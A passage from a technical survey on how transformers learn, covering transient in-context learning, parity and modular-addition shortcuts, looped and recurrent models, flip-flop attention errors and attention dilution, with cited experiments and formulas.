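
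Because the strategies share the second layer, learning one can help with the other. On data that only in-context learning could solve, the network made little progress from random weights, but learned quickly when its second layer started with weights from a network that had ended up with the hybrid strategy. In a network trained only on the hybrid strategy, however, the second layer was useful for in-context learning only between about 10 million and 32 million training sequences. Once the hybrid strategy had fully formed, in-context learning did not appear even when the training data allowed it.

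Singh and colleagues summarise these effects in a small mathematical model with the loss

(E₁ + μ) · E₂ + α‖a‖²‖d‖².

E₁ and E₂ are the errors of in-context learning and of the hybrid. Both errors depend on two shared vectors, which represent the second layer. The vectors a and d represent the two first-layer roles, and the last term penalises having both roles at once. If μ is above zero, only the hybrid can bring the loss to zero. In simulations, in-context learning still appears first because a has fewer entries than d and is faster to learn. If μ = 0, either strategy can reach zero loss, and the one learned faster persists. This result led to the experiment with identical images.

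### A trade-off between loss and complexity

In-context learning may also come first because it is simpler. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, compared transformers with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor considers only the tasks that occurred in training, while the generalising predictor considers every task that could have occurred. The log odds in favour of memorising after N training steps on D tasks are

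η = γN^(1−α) · ΔL(D) − ΔK(D).

ΔL is the amount by which memorising lowers the training loss, and ΔK measures how much more complex it is. The constants γ and α describe how fast evidence from training accumulates. Early on, the complexity term dominates and η is negative, so the model generalises. As N grows, even a small advantage in training loss outweighs the complexity. Setting η to zero gives the time of the switch:

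N* = (ΔK / (γΔL))^(1/(1−α)).

If α were 0.5, doubling ΔK/ΔL would make the generalising phase four times as long. More tasks make memorising more complex and reduce its advantage, so the time before the model switches to memorising should grow faster than the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues observed this when they trained transformers to estimate the mix of coloured balls in an urn. If ΔL is close to zero, generalisation could last indefinitely.

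The formula has three adjustable constants, one of them inside ΔK. After the researchers fitted these to a subset of the results, the formula closely predicted the transformers' outputs in the urn task, linear regression and a classification task with labelled examples. Mean agreement in the classification task was 92%. But the researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code for each predictor, which may not reflect how hard that predictor is for a transformer to learn. The formula also describes the transformers' behaviour without identifying the circuits that produce it.

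Increasing a model's size can favour either labels stored in the weights or labels in the prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues found more memorisation with wider feedforward layers, whereas Singh and colleagues (2023) found that in-context learning lasted longer with larger embeddings. These results need not conflict, because wider feedforward layers add room for stored answers, while larger embeddings may reduce competition for the space that both strategies use. None of these experiments varied feedforward width and embedding size together.

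### How many rules a model can store

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found limits on both sides of the transient phase. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols from Markov chains, in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. A model can predict the next symbol by counting which symbols followed the current one earlier in the sequence, which works for any chain, or by identifying which training chain produced the sequence and using that chain's stored probabilities.

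| Number of training chains | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | The model memorises the chains and never learns the counting rule |
| About 94 to 7,000 | The model learns the counting rule and later switches to memorised chains |
| More than about 7,000 | The model should keep the counting rule |

The lower limit depends on which circuit forms first. Adding more chains slows memorisation, but the counting circuit takes about the same time to form. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the counting circuit, the limit roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by giving the network the identity of each chain, the limit rose tenfold. Near the limit, the outcome also varied with the random seed, and a network either formed the counting circuit early or never formed it.

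The upper limit seems to depend on capacity. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the part that turns a chain's identity into predictions reduced the limit by a factor of ten. The time before memorisation takes over becomes too long to observe, so the figure of 7,000 is extrapolated from how this time grows with the number of chains. A second method gave about 5,000.

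Memorisation here still uses the context, as the hybrid strategy for images does. The network averages information about neighbouring symbols into a single vector, which identifies the chain. When Gibson and colleagues replaced this vector with one from another sequence, the network's predictions followed the other sequence's chain.

These results explain why in-context learning is transient when memorising gives a lower training loss, as it does for Markov chains. In the image task, in-context learning can also reach perfect training accuracy, so it must have some further disadvantage, such as imprecise matching, to explain its transience there.

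### When stored answers are a shortcut

Storing labels in the weights is a legitimate solution if classes and labels will never change, and it is the only one that works when the context has no example of the query's class. If the model is meant to follow the labels in its input, relying on stored labels is a shortcut. It gives the same answers as the intended rule on every bursty training sequence, but fails when a class is new or a label has changed.

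Gibson and colleagues describe transience as a form of overfitting. Only a test on new chains can detect it, because memorising the training chains lowers the loss on every sequence drawn from them, including sequences the model hasn't seen.

Noisy labels can favour either strategy, depending on whether the example and the query share the same errors. Suppose there are two classes and each label is wrong with probability 0.1. If the errors are independent, a model that always gives the usual label, stored in its weights, is wrong 10% of the time. A model that copies the label of one relevant example is wrong whenever exactly one of the two labels is flipped, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. But if an error always affects both labels, copying is never wrong, while the stored label is still wrong 10% of the time.

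The same conflict can arise in a language model when a prompt contradicts something the model has memorised. Chan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions about where a person lives. They then stated in the prompt that the person lived in an invented city, Kjheergg, and asked again. The original model answered "Kjheergg" all eight times. The fine-tuned model did so four times, gave the memorised city twice, and gave a different made-up name twice. This was a small test with deliberate memorisation, so it does not show that language models lose in-context learning during ordinary training.

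## Adding numbers modulo a base

In modular addition, every item in the sequence matters, whereas most of the tasks so far have had only one or a few relevant items for attention to find. The network adds the numbers in a sequence and gives the remainder after division by a fixed base, so 2, 1, 0, 3 and 4 add up to 0 modulo 5. With base 2 the task is called parity, and the network has to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, so changing any single bit changes the answer.

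A recurrent network can solve parity by keeping one bit of state and flipping it whenever it reads a 1. Updating a running quantity like this is called state tracking. The update has four cases, one for each combination of state and input, and they work for sequences of any length.

A transformer carries no state from token to token, but it can count by averaging. If an attention head gives equal weight to all the tokens read so far and each value is the bit itself, the output is the share of 1s. After 100 bits, the output is 0.50 for 50 1s, 0.51 for 51 and 0.52 for 52. The feedforward layer then has to turn these numbers into "even", "odd" and "even". One layer is enough for a string of any length, but the conversion amounts to a table with an entry for every possible count.

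### Parallel shortcuts

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied such solutions for finite automata in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states, whose next state depends only on the current state and the next input. The automaton for parity has two states, and the one for addition modulo 5 has five. A parallel shortcut is a network that computes an automaton's states over T steps using a number of layers that grows more slowly than T. The interesting shortcuts also have reasonably narrow layers, because a wide enough network could store the answer to every sequence.

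Liu and colleagues prove that every finite automaton has a parallel shortcut with about log₂ T layers. The construction treats each token as a function that acts on the state, and combines neighbouring functions in pairs. In parity, 0 means "keep the state" and 1 means "flip it", and two flips combine into a keep. Eight bits then take three layers:

| Stage | Contents |
|---|---|
| Input | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
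| As functions | flip, keep, flip, flip, keep, flip, keep, keep |
| After layer 1 | flip, keep, flip, keep |
| After layer 2 | flip, flip |
| After layer 3 | keep |

The final "keep" means the number of 1s is even. In each layer, attention heads bring two functions together and the feedforward layer combines them. A sequence of 100 tokens needs 7 layers, and a million tokens need 20.

For many automata, the number of layers a transformer needs depends on the number of states but not on the sequence length T, though the layers may have to be very wide. The Krohn–Rhodes theorem, a result from algebra, breaks these automata down into modular counters and memory units that hold a value until a token overwrites it. A single transformer layer can carry out either part.

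The exceptions are automata that contain certain complicated groups, such as S₅, the group of all 120 orderings of five items. A constant number of layers could track these orderings at every length only if the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ were equal, and most researchers believe they are not.

Each of these constructions is exactly correct for every sequence of the length it is built for. The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

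### What training finds

To test this, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, including parity, addition modulo every base from 3 to 8, and the orderings of five items. Each sequence had 100 random tokens, and the network predicted the state after every token. There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, so the networks could not have solved the task by memorising them.

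For every automaton, the best of 20 runs predicted more than 99% of the states correctly at some depth. Parity needed two layers, while the orderings of five items needed 13. Typical runs were less accurate. With eight layers, the best run on parity scored 99.7% and the median run scored 84.9%. The results show that gradient descent can find an accurate solution with few layers, but not that it does so reliably.

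The experiments mostly do not show which parallel shortcut a network used. One exception involves an automaton that moves left and right along a line with a wall at each end. Some attention heads located the most recent visit to a wall, and moves before that visit do not affect the current position. This matches a two-layer construction in the theory.

### Counts missing from training

A parallel shortcut can be exact in theory but fail to generalise when a network learns it from examples, because training may not teach the network every entry in the table of counts.

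A string of 100 fair bits has 50 ones on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5. A string with 80 ones is six standard deviations above the average, and only about one string in 1.8 billion has that many or more. A million training strings would almost certainly include none, so a counting network would not learn from them whether 80 is even or odd. Testing on ordinary held-out strings would not reveal this gap either. The flipping rule avoids the problem because a string with 80 ones uses the same four cases as any other.

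Liu and colleagues tested this by training a transformer on strings of 40 fair bits, where the number of ones averages 20 with a standard deviation of about 3.2. They then varied the probability of a 1 between 5% and 95%. At 95%, a string has 38 ones on average, 5.7 standard deviations above the training average. The transformer's accuracy dropped sharply as the probability moved away from 50%, with more errors on counts that were rarer in training. An LSTM trained on the same kind of data had perfect accuracy at every probability.

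Low counts caused more errors than high ones. During training, the network also had to output the parity of every partial string, so low counts appeared mostly near the beginning. In the test, they also appeared near the end. Shifting the position numbers at random during training made the transformer much more accurate on low counts, which suggests it had learned to associate counts with positions.

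The transformer's accuracy also fell steeply on strings longer than 40 bits, while the LSTM was perfect up to 128 bits, the longest length tested. Random shifts helped here too, as did removing the position vectors, but neither made the transformer perfect. Longer strings contain higher counts as well as new positions, so handling the new positions would not be enough for a network that counts.

### Recurrent networks that drift

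Some other recurrent networks do worse than the LSTM. In *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) trained recurrent networks on sequences of up to 60 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 1,000. The table gives the greatest length at which the best two-layer version of each network was still at least 90% accurate.

| Network | State update | Parity | Addition modulo 6 | Orderings of three items |
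|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Linear | 60 | 60 | Not learned |
| Mamba with negative multipliers | Linear | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Linear | 1,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Token-gated network | Linear | 700 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Simple recurrent network (tanh) | Nonlinear | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

"Linear" here means that, for a given input token, the new state is a linear function of the old one plus a constant. Chung and colleagues prove that such a network cannot correct certain errors if it represents the states exactly. Suppose h is 1 for "even" and −1 for "odd", so reading a 1 multiplies h by −1. If a small error changes h from 1 to 1.1, reading more 1s gives −1.1, 1.1, −1.1 and so on. The error never shrinks, and new errors add to it.

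A nonlinear update can pull the state back toward 1 or −1. The function −tanh(3h)/tanh(3) also swaps 1 and −1, but it turns 1.1 into about −1.002, which removes most of the error in one step. The theorem still allows linear networks to stay accurate for a long time if each new error is small enough, as several did on parity.

### How the training format changes the ranking

The tests described so far used sequences from outside the training distribution. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how many training examples a network needs to solve new sequences of the same lengths as those it was trained on. For each setting, the researchers searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs succeeded. They covered bases from 2 to 100 and maximum lengths from 5 to 30, which took more than 200,000 training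 runs.

The experiments compared a six-layer transformer with two single-layer recurrent networks: an LSTM and a dense state-space model, which multiplies its state by a full matrix that depends on the current token. They also compared three training formats. For the sequence 2, 1, 0, 3, 4, the running sums modulo 5 are 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0.

- **Final answer only:** the network reads the sequence and gives 0.
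- **Chain-of-thought:** the network reads the whole sequence and then writes 2, 3, 3, 1, 0.
- **Aligned chain-of-thought:** the network gives the running sum at each token as it reads it.

The table shows how many examples each network needed for parity on strings of 2 to 10 bits.

| Training format | Transformer | LSTM | Dense state-space model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 549 | 21 | 27 |
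| Chain-of-thought | 198 | 692 | 511 |
| Aligned chain-of-thought | 313 | 4 | 2 |

Only 2,044 strings of these lengths exist. When trained on final answers alone, the transformer needed more than a quarter of them to learn the task, and the LSTM needed about 1%. For strings of up to 20 bits, the LSTM needed 64 training strings in this format, while the transformer did not learn the task even with the largest available training set, about 2.1 million strings.

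Chain-of-thought reverses the ranking, putting the transformer ahead of the recurrent networks. The transformer can look back at the input and the sums it has already written, so each new sum takes only one addition. A recurrent network has to remember the entire input before it can write the first sum, so the format turns an easy state-tracking task into a recall task. The aligned format removes this memory requirement and provides a label at every token for one application of the update rule. For parity, that rule has only four cases, so a few strings can cover them all.

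The difference in how many examples the transformer needs with the two step-by-step formats grows with the base and the sequence length. With base 5 and sequences of up to 20 numbers, it needed about 1,700 examples with chain-of-thought and 2 million with the aligned format, in which it cannot read back its earlier sums.

These counts come from the most successful of 15 runs, so a typical run may need more data. The chain-of-thought runs counted as successful if the network predicted each sum well when given the correct earlier sums. A network that has to continue from its own mistakes could do worse.

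### The sharing factor

A network that has learned a reusable update rule should be able to apply what it learns at one length to another. Ebrahimi and colleagues measure this with the sharing factor,

κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint.

Here N₂ is the number of examples a network needs to handle only sequences of length 2, N₃ is the number for length 3, and so on up to the maximum length L. N_joint is the number one network needs to handle all these lengths. If κ is above 1, examples of one length help with the others. If κ is about 1, combining the lengths saves no examples, and if it is below 1, the lengths interfere with one another.

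For addition modulo 5 with chain-of-thought, the transformer's sharing factor was 0.28. At lengths up to 10, one network needed about 1,100 examples, while nine separate networks would have needed only about 300 in total. With final answers and with the aligned format, the transformer's factor was about 1 or lower, while the LSTM and the dense state-space model had factors far above 1. With chain-of-thought, those two models had factors of only about 1. Mamba was closer to the transformer than to the other recurrent networks. Results for the orderings of five items followed the same pattern.

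The low factors suggest that transformers learn a separate solution for each length. This evidence is indirect because the factor is based on amounts of data, not on an examination of the circuits inside a network.

The layout of the text may explain part of the interference. To write the next running sum, the transformer needs the previous sum, which it has just written, and one number from the input. In a sequence of n numbers, that number is always about n positions back, so the transformer may have to learn a separate positional link for each length, as in Kawata and colleagues' trigger task. Ebrahimi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

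### When writing out the steps helps

Chain-of-thought reduces the data a transformer needs, but it does not necessarily help with longer sequences. At twice the maximum training length, Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformer performed at or near chance in every format. Both recurrent networks were perfect or nearly perfect with the aligned format at small and medium bases, but close to chance with chain-of-thought.

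Pretraining did not solve the problem either. In *PAR*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, to follow five items through a series of swaps, writing down the full order after each one. The model was perfect on up to 32 swaps, the maximum in training, but with 256 or 512 swaps it gave the right final order in 0.8% of cases, about what guessing among the 120 possible orders would achieve.

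Liu and colleagues succeeded with a different layout, in which the running state came directly after each bit. The network read a bit, predicted the state, and then read both before the next prediction, so the information it needed for each step was always in the most recent tokens, however long the string.

This new training format did not improve length generalisation on its own, because the transformer could ignore the states and keep counting. Liu and colleagues also had to change the architecture by adding a penalty on attention to distant tokens, like the one in ALiBi. With both changes, the transformer was as accurate as the LSTM on changed frequencies and on longer strings. However, it was slower than the parallel shortcut, since it had to produce the states one after another.

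### Reusing layers

A transformer can get a running state from added recurrent layers or from looping, which applies the same layers repeatedly. Looping lets the transformer carry out more steps on longer inputs without more parameters. In the parity task of *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026), for example, the network applies a single layer once per bit and receives a training label only for the final answer.

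Three designs from late 2026 reuse layers in different ways:

- Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, apply a shared block of layers once for every swap in the input and train on the final order of five items.
- Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, feed the output from each token into the upper layers at the next token, so the state passes along the sequence as it does in a recurrent network.
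- Wang and colleagues loop the middle layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B and train each pass to predict the order after one more swap.

The table compares their accuracy on sequences longer than those in training. The last column is for a transformer without layer reuse, except in the bottom row, where it is for the model that wrote out its steps.

| Design | Task | Longest in training | Length in test | With reuse | Without |
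|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues, one shared layer | Swaps | 10 | 11–19 | 90.6% | 28.1% |
| Jung and colleagues, four shared layers | Swaps | 10 | 20–40 | 35.1% | 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Parity | 40 | 256 | 100% | 50% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Arithmetic modulo 5 | 39 | 63 | 93% | 33% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Swaps | 32 | 512 | 56% | 0.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | Swaps | 32 | 512 | 95.5% | 0.8% |

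Adding separate layers does not give the same benefit as reusing layers. The comparison model in the second row had 12 separate layers and was larger than the looped network. Similarly, *Inside the Loop* (2026) found that a looped network with four layers learned to follow longer chains of links than a 32-layer network with eight times as many parameters.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the feedback between tokens, accuracy on 64-bit parity fell from 100% to about 50%, which is chance. With feedback only once every four tokens, accuracy was 99%, and training was 2.3 times as fast in one test. But at that frequency, accuracy on tracking 64 swaps fell from 100% to 20%. Updating the network's state at every step again means giving up parallel speed.

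All three designs still have limits. Jung and colleagues' networks were close to chance on 40 to 80 swaps, and running up to three times as many passes did not help at that length. Accuracy also depended on the input format. Adding position vectors for every place in the sequence reduced accuracy on 11 to 19 swaps from 90.6% to 18.0%. When each swap was a short sentence instead of a single token, accuracy at those lengths was at most 0.3%, even though the network with position vectors was perfect on the training lengths.

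Zhang and colleagues' network did no better than an ordinary transformer at adding long decimal numbers. After training on numbers of up to eight digits, all the eight-layer networks predicted only 15–17% of the answer tokens correctly at 32 digits. Their network also stayed near chance when each input could rearrange all five items at once instead of swapping two.

Looping can also introduce its own shortcut. If the number of passes always matches the input length during training, the network can come to depend on either one. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, trace much of the variation in how training runs perform on longer inputs to this correlation. Varying the number of passes at random during training made the results more consistent, although it sometimes made a network settle on a poor solution.

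Errors can also build up over many passes. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, examined looped transformers that apply a series of operations to a starting value. One type kept the current value at a fixed position and moved its attention one token further on each pass, even beyond the training length. But on much longer inputs, the stored value degraded and the network rarely corrected its mistakes, much like the linear recurrent networks that drift.

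Wang and colleagues limit this drift by rescaling the state after every pass to the size it had after the first. In a test with at most 16 moves in training, the full method worked at 16 times the training length. It failed at about twice the training length without rescaling, and reached at most eight times the training length without the intermediate targets. Success also varied with the random seed. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the best of three runs was perfect at 16 times the training length, but the average was 81%.

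## Remembering one bit across distracting tokens

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) found in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* that transformers trained to remember the latest value of a single bit make occasional errors on unusual strings, while a much smaller LSTM makes none. The transformers make these errors even though the task, unlike modular addition, depends on only one token in the sequence, which attention should be able to look up directly.

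### The flip-flop language

A flip-flop is an electronic circuit that stores one bit. Strings in the flip-flop language consist of instructions, each followed by a bit. The instruction w writes the next bit to memory, i means that the next bit is irrelevant, and r reads the memory. The bit after r must therefore equal the bit after the latest w, as in

w 1 i 0 w 0 i 1 i 1 r 0

Here the second write replaces the stored 1 with 0, and the two ignored 1s change nothing. Every string starts with a write and ends with a read. The network only has to predict the bits that follow a read, because the others are random.

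Liu and colleagues used strings of 512 tokens, made up of 256 instructions each paired with a bit. The test strings were as long as the training strings but contained the instructions in different proportions.

| | Training | Sparse test | Dense test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore instructions | 80% | 98% | 10% |
| Write instructions | 10% | 1% | 45% |
| Read instructions | 10% | 1% | 45% |
| Average writes per string | 26 | 4 | 115 |
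| Chance that 100 instructions in a row contain no write | 1 in 38,000 | 37% | Almost 0 |

Sparse strings test memory over long distances, and dense strings test whether the network can ignore many outdated writes. All the strings have the same length, so unfamiliar positions cannot explain a failure.

A transformer with two layers and one head per layer can solve the task. The first layer marks every bit that follows a write. In the second layer, the score of position j is

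c · (m + j/T),

where m is 1 for a marked bit and 0 for anything else, T is the length of the string and c is a constant. The latest written bit always gets the highest score, but sometimes by a narrow margin. If two writes follow each other directly, their bits are two positions apart and their scores differ by 2c/T. For T = 512, an advantage of 8 requires c to be 2,048. The margin is similarly narrow when a bit written at the start of the string competes with an ignored bit near the end. A solution therefore exists, but this version of it needs large weights, and trained networks may find a different one.

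### A long tail of errors

The baseline transformer had six layers and 19 million parameters. Liu and colleagues trained it 500 times with different random seeds, for 10,000 steps each. It made no errors on ordinary test strings. On sparse and dense strings it was usually right, but its error rate varied widely between seeds and even between successive checkpoints of a single run. Changing just the starting weights or just the order of the data changed the result.

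The LSTM had one layer and 133,000 parameters, and trained for 500 steps, a twentieth as many as the Transformer. It made no errors in any of 100 runs. A recurrent network needs only to overwrite its state after a write and otherwise keep it, and the same update works for sparse and dense strings.

The transformers seem to have learned roughly the intended lookup without carrying it out reliably. Looking only at the most recent tokens would nearly always work in training, where the latest write is usually close by, but this shortcut doesn't fit the errors well. The transformers still made mistakes in dense strings, where the latest write is almost always recent. In sparse strings they were mostly right, even at distances where a network limited to recent tokens would have to guess.

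Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers in all to look for a remedy. The table lists the main ones, starting with the most effective.

| Change | Effect on errors |
|---|---|
| Train on an equal mixture of ordinary, sparse and dense strings | Far fewer on all three kinds, and none detected in 6 of 25 runs |
| Randomly set half of the embedding entries to zero during training | About 100 times fewer on sparse strings |
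| Penalise spread-out attention weights | About ten times fewer |
| Use position vectors that training does not adjust | Fewer on dense strings, no clear benefit on sparse ones |
| Train longer or on more ordinary strings | Fewer on sparse strings, more on dense ones |
| Change the size of the network | No consistent trend |

The mixture works by making the rare cases common, so the network no longer has to extrapolate to them. The counting networks for parity likewise failed mostly on counts that were rare in training. The six runs without a detected error may still make errors, since a test of about 350,000 reads cannot rule out an error rate of 1 in 100,000. Without the mixture, no combination of the other changes removed all the errors. The LSTM needed none of these changes, so the architecture matters as well as the data.

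### How attention becomes diluted

As in the copying task with rotary positions, adding tokens leaves less attention for the right one. If the target's score is 8 higher than every other token's, its attention weight is

e⁸ / (e⁸ + T − 1).

The target's weight is 0.85 for T = 512 and 0.42 for T = 4,096. The answer can still be right at 0.42, depending on the other tokens. Suppose the head averages the bits using its attention weights, and a later layer rounds the result to 0 or 1. If the other tokens contain equal numbers of 0s and 1s, they cancel out and the target decides the answer. If they all contain the opposite bit, the answer is wrong once the target's weight falls below one half, which happens at just under 3,000 tokens.

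*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that this dilution eventually affects every softmax head that attends to its whole input. If the highest and lowest scores among n tokens differ by at most δ, no token can have a weight above e^δ/n. A transformer with a finite vocabulary can produce only a limited range of scores, so all its attention weights approach zero as the input grows.

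How soon this matters depends on the spread δ. On about 4,000 tokens of code, δ averaged 5.7 across the heads of Google's Gemma 2B. A head with that δ could give a single token at most about 7% of its attention. The largest δ was 14.8, which would allow more than 99%, so some heads could still be sharp at this length.

In a separate experiment, Veličković and colleagues trained a network with one attention head on sets of up to 16 items to report a property of the largest item. Accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16 items, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384.

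Dilution can explain only some of the flip-flop errors, because all the strings have the same length. The value matrix can also remove the ignored bits from the head's output, so that only the writes contribute to it. If the latest write scores 4 higher than each earlier one, it gets 0.69 of the attention on writes when there are 26 writes, the training average, but 0.32 when there are 115, the average in dense strings. Sparse strings contain fewer writes than the training strings, so earlier writes should cause less dilution there. The errors on sparse strings probably have another cause, unless the network fails to remove the ignored bits.

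### Sharp attention on the wrong token

A head can also put nearly all its weight on the wrong token. Liu and colleagues found this in small networks trained on a simpler version of the task, in which each token writes 0, writes 1 or does nothing. They trained a one-layer network on strings of 500 tokens and tested it on longer ones. One test string contained a write, 32 empty tokens, a second write and then 800 empty tokens. The network at first attended to the latest write, but its attention gradually shifted until it was almost entirely on recent empty tokens, which contained no information about the stored bit.

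This network represented position as a number that grows steadily along the string. When position i attends to position j, the score includes a term k · i · j, where k depends on the trained weights. We ignore the terms that grow more slowly. Suppose k is 0.00001 and its content gives a write in first position an advantage of 8.

- At position 500, the product term adds 2.5 to the score of the current token and almost nothing to the write's score. The write still wins.
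- At position 1,000, the term adds 10 to the score of the current token, which now beats the write.

A negative k causes the opposite error. It lowers the scores of recent tokens most, so in a long enough string an old write outscores a new one. Liu and colleagues prove that such a head can be right at every length only if k is exactly zero. A small deviation from zero may not show up in training on 500 tokens. The proof covers one layer with this position scheme, so it shows how the baseline's errors could arise but doesn't establish that they do.

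The penalty on spread-out attention can make this problem worse. Ordinary training moves attention towards tokens that are more useful than average, but the penalty favours concentration on any token, including a wrong one. Some penalised networks learned to attend to the first write in the string and ignore later ones. This happened more often when half the training tokens were writes than when a tenth were. Liu and colleagues suggest that early tokens have an advantage because more positions can attend to them during training.

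Attention weights alone can also mislead researchers looking for these errors. Some networks without the penalty gave the most weight to an irrelevant token and still answered correctly, because the value matrix can remove what that token contributes.

### A possible link to language-model errors

Liu and colleagues also tested language models on flip-flop strings written in English. The writes were "Alice turns the light on" and "Alice turns the light off", and one of the sentences to ignore was "Bob eats a banana". The models, which ranged from GPT-2 to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, had to complete "The light is turned". Larger models tended to do better, but every model became less accurate as the text grew longer.

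The researchers suggest that language models contain internal circuits that work like flip-flops, and that lapses in these circuits might cause some of the errors in which a model contradicts information in its own prompt. Their experiments do not test this hypothesis. The light-switch errors could have other causes, such as the unfamiliar format, and researchers can't easily isolate a single memory circuit in a large model or control what the model has learned from its training data.

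Two studies give more direct evidence that attention becomes diluted in language models. Veličković and colleagues asked Gemma 2B for the maximum of a list and found that its first-layer attention spread out as the list grew. *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (2025) found that the output of Llama-3.2-1B's first attention layer varied less between random-token inputs as the inputs became longer, as one would expect if each output averages over more tokens. Neither measurement connects dilution to particular false statements.

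### Sharper attention without the penalty

Lowering the temperature, a number that divides all the scores before the softmax, makes attention sharper without further training. At a temperature of zero, the highest-scoring token gets all the weight. Veličković and colleagues advise against using zero because in large sets the wrong item sometimes scores highest, and the right one would then contribute nothing. They instead lowered the temperature depending on how spread out the attention was. In their experiment on picking out the largest item, this raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% with 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% with 16,384. The gains were larger when the network could adapt to the change. Gemma 2B, fine-tuned with the adjustable temperature, improved on nearly all of 30 algorithmic tasks.

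Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *TRA*, changed how content and position combine. Their method, Threshold Relative Attention, works in three steps:

1. Remove every token whose content score is zero or negative.
2. Number the remaining tokens backwards from the query, so the nearest is 1, the next is 2, and so on.
3. Multiply each token's softmax term by δ raised to that number, where δ is between 0 and 1 and the network computes it from the query.

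Suppose a head keeps only the written bits and gives them equal content scores. The latest write is then always number 1, however many ignored tokens follow it. Its weight is at least

1 / (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1 − δ.

With δ = 0.01, the latest write gets at least 99% of the attention in both sparse and dense strings. This avoids dilution and prevents ignored tokens from changing the distance.

Opper and colleagues compared their method with other ways of handling position in four-layer transformers. The table shows the percentage of strings in which every answer was right, averaged over four seeds.

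| Method | Sparse strings | Dense strings |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit positions | 99.97% | 0.15% |
| Learned absolute positions | 90.6% | 27.4% |
| Rotary positions | 72.8% | 100% |
| Forgetting Transformer | 93.4% | 100% |
| Threshold Relative Attention | 100% | 100% |

The Forgetting Transformer also reduces the weight of older tokens, but it counts ignored tokens as part of the distance. Its lower score on sparse strings supports the idea that ignored tokens can disrupt the lookup by adding to the distance. But the two methods also differ in whether they remove irrelevant tokens from the softmax, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the distance rule. Four seeds are also few for a task whose results vary so much between runs.

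### When the answer depends on many tokens

Sharper attention suits the flip-flop task because only one token matters, but it can hurt when the answer depends on several. Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025), in *SSA*, trained transformers to decide whether every number in a list was positive. The training numbers came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When a test list included 70, the network put almost all its attention on that number and classified the whole list as positive, even when other numbers were negative. The network could still classify the sign of a large number on its own, so the problem lay in combining the numbers.

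Scaled Signed Averaging (SSA) replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly. A positive score x contributes (1 + bx)ⁿ, and a negative one contributes (1 + b|x|)⁻ⁿ, where b and n are trainable. For four tokens with scores of 10, 1, 1 and 1, softmax gives the first token 99.96% of the attention, while SSA with b = 1 and n = 2 gives it 91%. If all four scores become ten times as large, softmax leaves practically nothing for the other three tokens, but SSA still leaves them about 3% combined.

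SSA reduced errors on lists with large numbers and on longer lists. It also lowered the perplexity of a language model with 114 million parameters from 21.86 to 19.73 on text like its training data and from 24.58 to 22.07 on Wikipedia. Networks with SSA still struggled with strong changes in the data.

The slower growth would be a disadvantage in the flip-flop task if the scores stayed the same. With b = 1 and n = 2, a target with score 8 among 511 tokens with score 0 gets 14% of the attention, compared with 85% under softmax. Training could compensate by changing the scores, b or n.

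Concentrated attention may also affect in-context regression, where a network must infer a function from examples in its input. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on noiseless examples of lines and other polynomials. Two different points determine a line, so ordinary least squares recovers any line exactly. The transformers were nearly perfect when the coefficients lay in the training range, but their errors rose steeply outside it.

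Training on a wider range helped up to a point. The table gives the mean squared error for lines. Each row's training range applies to both the inputs and the coefficients, while the test inputs always lie between −1 and 1.

| Training range | Test coefficients within ±1 | Within ±5 | Within ±10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 0.000009 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| ±5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.61 |
| ±10 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
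| ±100 | 2,218 | 2,472 | 2,093 |

As in the flip-flop task, covering the unusual cases in training reduced the errors, but here it also made the network less accurate on the original range. At ±100, the network did badly even though all the test values were within its training range, probably because the targets were so large and varied that training was harder.

A network trained on inputs from 0 to 1 also failed on inputs from −1 to 0, so the size of the numbers does not fully explain the failures. The final normalisation layer limits how large the output can be, but a network trained without it made errors about as bad on larger coefficients.

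Naim, Bolte and Asher then measured how many examples the attention used. If the attention weights are a₁, a₂ and so on, the effective context size is

1 / Σ aⱼ².

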